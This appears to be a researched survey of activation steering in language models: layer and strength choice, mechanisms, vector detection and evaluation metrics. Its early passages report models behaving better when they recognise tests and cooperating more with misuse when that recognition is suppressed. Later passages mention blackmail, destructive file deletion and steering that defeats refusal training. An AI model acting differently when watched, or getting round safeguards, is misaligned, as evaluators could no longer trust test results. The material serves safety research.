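A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse in real use. Developers can check for this by suppressing the recognition and running the test again. Anthropic did so before release as part of the safety assessment in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025). *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the experiment. Claude had become more likely to recognise evaluations during its later training, and SAE features related to evaluations had become active more often. The researchers steered against those features and against vectors from contrast pairs, such as statements that a scenario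 was real or fictional. Claude then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, puts the rate of misaligned behaviour at 0% without steering and 8% with test recognition suppressed.

An increase from 0% to 8% shows that the unsteered score was too reassuring only if the vector removed the model's recognition of tests and nothing else. This is hard to establish, as the February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that steering modestly increased Claude's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offers two explanations. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or Claude may spot misuse partly by asking whether a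 request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests, and steering had disabled a safeguard. Steering also had little effect on recognition that Claude didn't put into words, so it can appear to have removed the model's awareness of being tested when it has mainly removed the model's remarks about it.

In April 2026 Anthropic included a similar experiment in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party digest of the card, the steered model again cooperated more with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The pattern across the two models is some evidence against the idea that they would misbehave much more if they didn't recognise tests. It can't rule that out as long as the steered models still recognise tests without saying so.

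The Mythos Preview card also describes using emotion vectors to investigate destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion digest, reports that vectors for positive emotions reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the "happy" vector made blackmail less common, so a developer can't assume that steering towards a pleasant emotion makes a model safer in general.

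### Steering as a product

Golden Gate Claude was a one-day demonstration with a single fixed feature. The interpretability company Goodfire let customers choose features themselves through a service called Ember, which launched in December 2024, according to Contrary Research. Customers could search for features, change their strength and save the result as a variant of the model, according to Goodfire's *Quickstart*. Ember worked on open models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, according to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*. Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and let safety researchers apply for access to them, according to its *Our Approach to Safety*.

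Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* presented feature steering as a kind of fine-tuning that needed no data or code. In February 2026, the company added a notice that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API for SAE features. Goodfire is moving its interpretability work to Silico, a platform that also covers life sciences and robotics.

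## Choosing the layer, token position and strength

Steering a model requires choosing a strength, an injection layer and the token positions to change. Poor choices can make a good method look useless. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* reports that small changes to the layers and tokens used to compute the vectors made it possible to steer towards hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer towards.

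### Layer

In the first layers, the residual stream still consists mostly of the token's embedding, so a vector computed there mainly represents words. In the last layers, few attention heads and MLPs remain to act on the vector, so it can do little more than make certain words more likely.

The best layers usually lie between the early and late layers. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the strongest effect about 40% of the way through the network, close to the best layers in the original CAA sweep. Both studies used Llama 2, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The best layers may differ for other models and behaviours.

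### Strength as a fraction of activation length

Activations differ in length between layers and between models, so adding the same vector can make a large change in one place and a negligible one in another. Suppose a vector of length 10 is perpendicular to the activation it is added to. If the activation has length 20, the sum has length 22.4 and points 27 degrees away from the original activation. If the activation has length 200, the sum has length 200.2 and is only 3 degrees away. The next layer normalises its input, so the vector's effect depends on its length as a fraction of the sum's length, which is 0.45 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Turning the longer activation by 27 degrees would take a vector of length 100.

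Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, therefore define strength relative to the activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the activation's length and v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. In the example, α is 0.5 for the short activation and 0.05 for the long one. Xenos and colleagues recompute ‖h‖ at every token. Others use the average length at the injection layer, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for the emotion vectors.

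Relative strength makes layers and models easier to compare, but two vectors of the same length can have very different effects. In two small models, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that vectors from probes needed about 20 times as much strength as mean-difference vectors. For sentiment targets in Gemma-2-9B, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) used multipliers from 1 to 8 for mean-difference vectors and from 10 to 24 for RePS vectors.

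*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with built-in concept directions and sets each concept's strength so that its largest effect on any output token's logit equals a fixed target. For example, if one unit of strength raises the most affected logit by 0.5 and the target is 4, the strength is 8. This puts concepts on a common scale based on their effect on single words, though a behaviour such as honesty may depend little on any one word.

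### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how steering strength affects a simplified language model. The model learns one activation for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get logits, with no attention heads, MLPs or normalisation. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of words, one per concept. Each context contains words from only one group, and a word is more likely after a context from its own group. The theory also assumes that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

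Steering with a mean difference v adds αWv to the logits. Because the model is perfectly trained, the entry of Wv for a word z equals, up to a constant shared by all words,

M(z) = average log p(z) after contexts with the concept − average log p(z) after contexts without it

The steered probability of z is therefore proportional to p(z)e^(αM(z)). Suppose the only words are "joyful", "happy" and "table", with M values of 2, 1 and 0.

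| Strength α | "joyful" | "happy" | Both joy words | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.057 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The joint probability of the joy words rises along an S-shaped curve as strength increases, as the theory predicts for any target concept. The probability of "happy" rises at first, then falls as "joyful" replaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most words rises and falls in this way, and that it peaks at a lower strength for words outside the target concept than for words inside it. At moderate strengths the model is therefore more likely to produce words from the concept and still uses several of them, while at high strengths it repeats a very small set of words.

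For small α, the theory predicts that cross-entropy on the training data rises by ½Vα², where V is the average variance of M(z) over the model's possible next words. Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the increase, and a very small strength causes almost none. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption of perfect training, since changing a model that already matches its data can only make it worse. The result also concerns an average over all text, so it is compatible with Turner and colleagues' finding that a wedding vector improved predictions on sentences about weddings.

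They also prove that in a real transformer, as in the two-word model, the prompt's influence on the output fades away as α grows. Cross-entropy then stops rising because the output no longer changes.

They tested these predictions on 11 language models, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed the predicted curve in all of them. They also had a language model judge whether the concept appeared in the steered text. Its frequency mostly followed an S-shape, but for some layers and concepts a punctuation mark became the likeliest token and the text broke down. The theory gives the shape of these curves, not the strength at which a particular model will fail, so they recommend a search in two steps:

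1. Find the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, meaning that it puts nearly all probability on a few tokens or ignores the prompt.
2. Below that limit, choose the strength that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a fixed budget.

### Which behaviours respond

At high strengths, a behaviour can become less visible in written answers even if the words associated with it keep getting more likely. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with multipliers from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance. Trait scores typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate multiplier and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* helps to reconcile this with the S-shaped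 curve. It found that as strength increased, fewer answers were steered too little and more were steered too much, so the share of successful answers rose and then fell.

The next table compares trait scores under steering with those of the same model when a prompt asked for the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
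| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. But in their sweep over multipliers, personas and formatting styles reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined earlier. Bas and Novak don't reconcile the two rankings, and only the poor result for public figures appears in both. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that surface features of text were harder to steer than more abstract concepts, which conflicts with the high peaks for formatting.

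Steering reduced quality far more than prompting did. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0 compared with about 80. These averages cover all trials, so they may overstate the loss at a well-chosen strength. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and another layer might have worked better for some behaviours.

They found no easy way to predict which vectors would work. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the average trait score (−0.05). Using more examples did help. For a "vegan" persona, vectors computed from larger datasets could be used with higher multipliers before quality collapsed.

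### How long to keep steering

A program can add the vector to the prompt only, to the first few tokens or to every token the model generates. Even a brief change can have lasting effects, because attention heads at later positions read the altered activations and the model continues from what it has already written. If the program steers every token, each one receives a new change as well as the effects of earlier ones.

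Over a long conversation, these pushes can accumulate. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and counted the replies that were both fluent and about the target concept. With CAA, the share fell from 36% at the start to 10% at the end. The model still mentioned the concept in about half of its replies, but fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as it got stuck in repetition. With a system prompt, the share of replies meeting both criteria fell from 91% to 71%. With the team's own vectors, from which they had removed directions shared with other concepts, it fell only from 93% to 80%, even though these vectors also acted on every token. The damage depends on what else the vector contains as well as how long steering lasts.

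In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested much shorter interventions. Their method, prefix steering, adds the vector at the last token of the prompt and then either stops or continues for a few generated tokens. They compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole answer in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a mathematical solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain-text answer.

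In one study, researchers tried nine layers for each model and task, from 10% to 90% of the network's depth, and strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. They used 50 tuning examples to choose the setting that produced the strongest behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the model's score on general questions or mathematics.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's general ability. In the refusal experiment on OLMo 3 7B, steering more tokens added a little control but reduced general ability more. When steered only at the last prompt token, the model began its answer to a request about drug synthesis with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Steering may only have had to determine the first word in that example, but the mathematical tasks suggest a longer-lasting effect, because the required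 format appears only after the model has written out its reasoning.

Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the effect persists because of the altered activations or because of the words already written. Having an unsteered model continue from the opening words of a steered answer would help distinguish these explanations.

Stronger steering at one token can partly replace weaker steering at many. If an attention head gives equal weight to five steered positions, steering only one of them at five times the strength has about the same effect on that head's output. This approximation holds only locally, because repeated steering also changes how the model computes each later activation.

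Gradually reducing the strength is another option. Zhu and Zhu tested a linear decline to zero and an exponential one,

cₜ = c₀e^(−t/128)

where c₀ is the initial strength and t counts tokens from the end of the prompt. After 128 tokens, 37% of the initial strength remains, and after 512 tokens 2% does. Neither schedule consistently improved on a short prefix in both control and ability, and neither did two methods that adapt the strength as the model writes.

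Prompting did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering controlled refusal and plain-text answers better. The models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, so steering may be most useful where an instruction goes against a model's habit. Each strength in the grid was ten times the previous one, so Zhu and Zhu could have missed better settings for any of the methods, including full steering.

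### Are larger models harder to steer?

Two studies reach opposite conclusions. Ali and colleagues applied CAA to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that its effect on refusal weakened with size. They fitted the peak effect y to the number of parameters x, in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so almost all of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any decline across three models, so the term "scaling laws" in the title overstates the result. Beaglehole and colleagues found the opposite trend in newer and larger models.

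Several differences in method could explain the conflict:

| | Ali and colleagues | Beaglehole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Refusal | Hundreds of concepts |
| Vector | Mean difference | Recursive Feature Machine |
| Layers | One at a time | One vector in every layer |
| Strength | Fixed by the average length of the differences | Chosen for each concept and model |
| Models | Three sizes of Llama 2 | Newer and older models |

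Strength may matter most. A fixed multiplier becomes a smaller relative change if activations are longer in a larger model and the vector doesn't grow in proportion. Ali and colleagues instead propose that the additional layers of a larger model drown out the vector. Steering every layer might overcome this, because it changes the activations again at later layers. Refusal is also an unusual target, since chat models are already trained to refuse. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. Beaglehole and colleagues' comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because newer models differ in their training too.

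Two informal results suggest that larger models can still be harder to steer toward some targets. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tried to steer Gemma 3 models into calling a caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test used a handful of questions and a vector from one contrast pair, and the write-up suggests that overriding a known fact may be especially difficult. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* reports that larger Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models more often corrected themselves after going off topic, even while steering continued, but calls the evidence for a size effect preliminary.

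The evidence suggests only that a fixed push at one layer may not be enough in a larger model. It doesn't show that larger models resist well-tuned steering in general. A fair test would compare steering one layer with steering all layers, using one model family, the same behaviours and the same relative strengths.

### A procedure for choosing the settings

The following search combines the two-step method with Zhu and Zhu's tuning procedure.

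1. Choose a measure of the behaviour and a measure of damage, such as accuracy on general questions. Set aside some prompts for tuning and others for the final test.
2. Compute a vector at each of nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the network's depth, and rescale it to length 1.
3. At each layer, steer every generated token with strengths of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 times the average activation length. Discard settings that produce repetition or similar answers to unrelated prompts.
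4. Among the rest, keep the setting with the strongest behaviour that stays within the damage budget. Zhu and Zhu's limit of 80% would let accuracy fall from 60% to 48%, which is too much for many uses.
5. At the chosen layer, try steering only the last prompt token and then the first five tokens, with a new search over strength each time.
6. If nothing works, compute the vectors from other tokens before concluding that the model can't be steered towards the behaviour.
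7. Run the best setting once on the test prompts, alongside a good written instruction. Repeat the search whenever the model changes.

Testing the 54 settings in steps 2 to 4 on 50 tuning prompts produces 2,700 answers. A success rate near 50% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of the 54 settings will probably look better in tuning than it is. The final test corrects for this, but only for prompts like the ones in it. Neither tuning nor the final test can guarantee that the vector shifts the model's behaviour in the intended direction on every input or leaves unmeasured behaviour unchanged.

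## How an added vector acts on later layers

Later layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector added at one layer stays in the stream until the end of the network, where it directly changes the logits. The vector also becomes part of the input to every later attention head and MLP, and they add their responses to the stream.

Adding a constant vector at one layer causes a change in later layers that varies with the text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) measured this change by steering one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and comparing the activations at each later layer with those of an unsteered run. One layer after injection, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with an average cosine of at least 0.8 between a token's change and the mean change. The average cosine then fell, though never below 0.3, and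 rose again near the output.

### Normalisation, attention and MLPs

In many recent models, normalisation divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. A long steering vector increases this divisor, which shrinks everything else in the layer's input. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, the part that came from the text falls to 71% of its usual size.

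An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the normalised activation at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. A steering vector can therefore change which positions a head attends to, by changing the queries and keys, and what it copies from them, by changing the values.

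The effect through the values takes a simple form. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that position i gives to position j, xⱼ the activation at j, and W the matrix that turns an activation into the head's output. If the program adds αv at every position, then, leaving out normalisation, the output at i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼW(xⱼ + αv) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼWxⱼ + αWv

The last term contains no attention weights because the weights add up to 1. Suppose a head reads two positions with values 2 and 5, and steering adds 3 to both. The head's output rises by 3 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 (from 2.3 to 5.3) or 0.2 and 0.8 (from 4.4 to 7.4).

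*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) extends the derivation to include normalisation. Each position then has its own divisor, so the added term keeps its direction but its size depends on the text and the attention weights. If the program steers only some positions, the term also shrinks as those positions receive a smaller share of the attention.

Steering has less scope to change the attention pattern. Without normalisation or position encoding, it adds three terms to the score between positions i and j. Two of them are the same for every j: the product of the original query at i with the vector's key, and the product of the vector's query with its own key. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax, so only the third term, the product of the vector's query with the original key at j, can redistribute attention.

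MLPs are nonlinear, so their response to an added vector depends on the rest of the activation. For example, a neuron might output its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a vector raises the input by 3, the output rises by 3 if the input was 2, by 1 if it was −2, and not at all if it was −5. This is one reason the fourth premise, that a vector has a similar effect on every input to the model, can fail.

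### The route that refusal steering takes

Cheng and colleagues traced these routes in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their vector was the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the predicted token. Then they kept the steered values in the most important connections and reset the others to their unsteered values. Keeping between 8% and 11% of the connections after the injection layer recovered 85% of steering's effect on the choice of token, while keeping only the remaining connections recovered almost none of it.

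They also blocked one route at a time while the model generated text. The table shows how much steering success fell, averaged over the three models and over both steering directions, towards and away from refusal.

| Blocked route | Loss of success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 8.8 |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.0 |
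| Only the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.2 |

The losses overlap because the components take input from one another. Attention patterns mattered more in Llama, where freezing them caused a loss of up to 15 points. The test can't remove all of steering's influence on the patterns, because the researchers computed the unsteered patterns on text the steered model had already written.

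Multiplying the vector by a head's matrix W shows which words the head's added term favours. One head in Gemma favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". In some cases the heads' terms favoured relevant words even though the steering vector resembled only meaningless tokens. This supports the third premise, that later layers respond to an added direction as they would to a natural one, although the researchers selected the words from each head's top 20. Another head counteracted the vector by removing harm-related content that other heads had added.

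In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors from different methods acted through largely the same connections. They compared the mean-difference vector with two others, one trained with a likelihood loss and one with a preference loss. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. The connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. The vectors weren't fully independent, because the researchers trained the other two on answers that the mean-difference vector had helped produce.

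Setting about 85% of each vector's entries to zero in Gemma, or 96% in Llama, also preserved most of the effect. So the second premise, that the data recover the behaviour's direction and not a correlate, may hold for only part of a vector. The study covers one behaviour and one injection layer per model, and other behaviours may depend more on attention patterns. Stronger steering may also disrupt attention enough to harm the model's general ability.

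### A vector that learned an opening word

Sinii and colleagues trained vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to math problems. They trained each vector separately, at a single layer, and several substantially improved accuracy.

The vector added at the last layer can only change the logits. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. When the researchers put "To" at the end of each prompt instead of adding the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector favoured "Step". Adding that word to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose the most likely next token, perhaps because the vector also changed every later token. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a vector has captured the ability to reason.

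The vector one layer earlier did more, and the researchers traced its route through the final layer by adding it at different points inside that layer. Adding it after the attention heads, so that only the MLP and the output received it, kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. In Qwen, adding it to the values of a single head recovered the rest, while adding it to any head's queries or keys had little effect. A new vector trained at the point between attention and the MLP did as well as the original. Besides "To", the Qwen vector promoted words that continue the working, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution".

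Vectors trained at earlier layers changed the final activations in similar average directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between their effects. The last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with these effects. However, as the change from an early vector passed through later layers, it was almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers. Steering at different layers can therefore produce similar outputs through different internal changes.

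### Many vectors, one behaviour

If several vectors produce the same behaviour, we can't tell from the behaviour which of them, if any, the model uses to represent it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call this non-identifiability and prove it for small added vectors. Adding a small αv changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If a nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have approximately the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of u, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

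For example, if the two-word model's stream had a third number that neither logit used, adding (1, −1, 0) or (1, −1, 7) would change the probabilities identically, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.2. A probe could still read the third number, and a mean difference would include it if its average differed between the two sets of examples.

The proof needs a direction u that the model ignores, and there is only weak evidence that real models have many. J changes with the prompt, so the model would have to ignore the same u on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't measure J. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably in only 57 to 139 of thousands of dimensions. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 199 dimensions, and a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output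 strongly.

Their experiments added random perpendicular vectors to mean-difference vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. Automatic classifiers rated the outputs about the same with and without the addition, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. The logits still changed. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering itself had.

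Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more than adding a vector did, but replacement is also a larger change to the activations. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart, so adding one should change the logits about 71% as much as swapping one for the other. In Qwen, the ratio was 67% to 73%.

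The experiments therefore support a weaker claim, that many vectors can produce the same rating for a trait while differing in their other effects. This fits the hundreds of perpendicular "write code" vectors described earlier. Not every direction works, however. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at two layers, constrained to be perpendicular to the original, and neither matched its performance. For the second premise, the weaker claim means that successful steering doesn't prove that the data recovered the model's own direction for the behaviour.

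### Activations that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, when a model's initial weights are drawn at random, a steered activation differs with probability 1 from every activation that a prompt could produce.

1. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they can be numbered one by one, while activation space is continuous. The activations that prompts produce are isolated points with gaps between them.
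2. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is a smooth function of the model's weights. It belongs to a class called real-analytic functions, which are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero.
3. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero. A match between the two prompts therefore has probability zero. A countable number of such cases still has a total probability of zero.
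4. A mean-difference vector depends on the same weights, so the argument covers it too. Someone could choose a vector that lands exactly on another prompt's activation, but the activations at the next token would then almost surely differ.

Earlier work had shown that ordinary training preserves this kind of property. The proof treats activations as real numbers, and Mishra and colleagues leave rounding in actual computers for future work. The proof also doesn't address distance. Shifting the whole numbers by a random amount almost surely gives results that aren't whole numbers, but each is within 0.5 of one.

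In their experiments on three small models, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations worked on natural activations but failed on steered ones at the first token. The natural activations nearest to the steered ones usually belonged to the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour. In Llama-3.2-1B, prompts with many examples of compliance eventually weakened refusal, as steering did, but they moved the activations further from the steered ones.

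Different activations can lead to the same words, so a prompt might still produce the steered behaviour, though Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as if their result ruled this out. They are right about the narrower safety point that making a model misbehave by steering it doesn't show that a user could do the same with prompts alone. A simple text-based attack never succeeded against one Llama model with special safety training, while steering succeeded 91% of the time.

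### Text that imitates a vector

In his ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) looked for text that has the same effect as a vector. He first added an "answer in German" vector at the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the model's answer, and recorded the resulting activations at four layers. A search then changed a 20-token suffix one token at a time to bring the unsteered model's activations at those positions closer to the recorded ones.

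With a separate suffix for each of 30 English prompts, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 87% of the time. Adding the vector itself at the same positions produced German answers 90% of the time. Three other small models reached 97% to 100% with suffixes. The interesting result is that matching the activations was enough, since simply asking can also make a model answer in German. Akar also averaged the activation changes that the Gemma suffixes caused and used the result as a steering vector, which produced German answers 80% of the time.

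This is compatible with the proof because the suffix matches the target only approximately and at a few positions. The search reduced the distance to the target without bringing it to zero, but a close match is enough for the model to produce German words. Matching more positions was harder. When Akar placed the optimised text before the prompt and tried to match steered activations at the prompt's tokens as well, success at the same strength fell from 60% to 33%.

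A close match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. Suffixes that imitated a vector against refusal were less successful, even though the search brought their activations about as close to the target. The effect of the remaining difference depends on its direction as well as its size, so the distance between a steered activation and the nearest natural one isn't enough to predict whether later layers will process them similarly.

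### Can a model detect the vector?

If a model can distinguish an injected vector from any activation the text would produce, its later layers process the two at least somewhat differently. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by injecting vectors for concepts such as "bread" into Claude and asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when nothing had been injected.

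Naming the concept is weak evidence of detection, because a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Reporting an injection is better evidence, since the vector has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected. But steering might make a model more willing to answer "yes", and tests without injection can't rule this out because they add no vector that could have that effect. One critic found a similar shift towards "yes" in Mistral-22B on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. However, the model also detected injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

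*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studied the process in Gemma 3 27B using 500 concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, instead fine-tuned seven models to detect injections and tested them on 121 new concepts. The table gives results from both studies.

| Model | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before chat training | 40–42% | 42% |
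| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 39% | 0% |
| Same, half the strength | 11% | 0% |
| Same, half the strength, refusal direction removed | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned to detect injections | 95.5% | 0% |

Before chat training, Gemma reported an injected vector equally often whether or not there was one. OLMo's developers published versions from each stage of training, and the first to detect injected vectors reliably was the one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

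The researchers traced detection in the chat version of Gemma to two groups of features in its MLPs. Features called gates promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected vector activates many other features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their unsteered values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. A single "yes" direction can't explain all detection. In 23% of pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection whether it was added or subtracted, and a single direction could respond to only one of these.

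Fonseca Rivera and Africa found a more specialised detector. In their fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the changes caused by different concept vectors gradually turned towards one shared direction in later layers. The model detected 91% of vectors computed with logistic regression, which resembled its training vectors, but only 1% of those computed with PCA, which didn't. It also gave false alarms on 6% of random vectors of the same length. A developer could therefore avoid detection by this model by computing the vector differently.

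These results complicate the use of steering in safety tests, such as Anthropic's attempts to suppress Claude's recognition of evaluations, because a model might take the steering itself as a sign of a test. So far, the evidence for models not trained to detect steering comes from asking them directly. Detection was less reliable when the prompt didn't mention injections and asked only whether anything seemed unusual.

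Detecting a vector also didn't help models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Gemma 2 9B gave the targeted wrong answer 14% of the time before detection training and 40% after it, and the other four models they tested also became easier to steer. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

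## Measuring success, and the damage to fluency, capability and safety behaviour

A steering vector can change a model's answers on one test but not on another, so whether steering has worked depends partly on how it is measured. Most studies use one or more of four measures.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Compares the model's probabilities for fixed answers, such as A and B | What the model writes in its own words |
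| Model judge | A second language model rates the written answer | Anything its instructions don't ask about |
| Perplexity | Tests how well a language model predicts the steered text | False statements in fluent text |
| Benchmark accuracy | Counts correct answers to questions unrelated to the behaviour | Changes in tone, style or long answers |

### From answer letters to written answers

Suppose a question asks whether the model wants more power and offers answer A (yes) and answer B (no). The logits are 1 for A and 2 for B, so A has a probability of 0.27. A steering vector that raises A's logit by 1 and lowers B's by 1 increases A's probability to 0.73, which looks like a clear success.

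Without the letters, the model can begin with "Yes" (logit 1), "No" (logit 2) or "As" (logit 5), as in "As an AI, I don't want power". The same vector again raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. This raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.02 to 0.05, but the model still begins with "As" 94% of the time. Unless the vector also changes the words after "As", most readers will see the same answer as before. A test that scores only the letter also can't detect broken text after it.

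Judging written answers avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the judge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of one widely used set of judging instructions, in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge was about as reliable as another person, which is only moderately reliable. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random disagreement but not a judge's consistent bias towards some kinds of text.

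Perplexity can improve as text gets worse, because endlessly repeated phrases are easy to predict. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) therefore also measured the share of adjacent word pairs that were distinct. "The food was good today" contains four pairs, all different, so it scores 1. "Good good good good good" contains the same pair four times, so it scores 0.25.

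### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Its 500 concepts come from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain it. For each concept, the steered model answers ten general instructions at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five are used to calculate the score.

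A judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, S is 0. The table compares this score with an ordinary average.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
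| Good in every respect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Awkwardly worded | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Repeats the concept's name endlessly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

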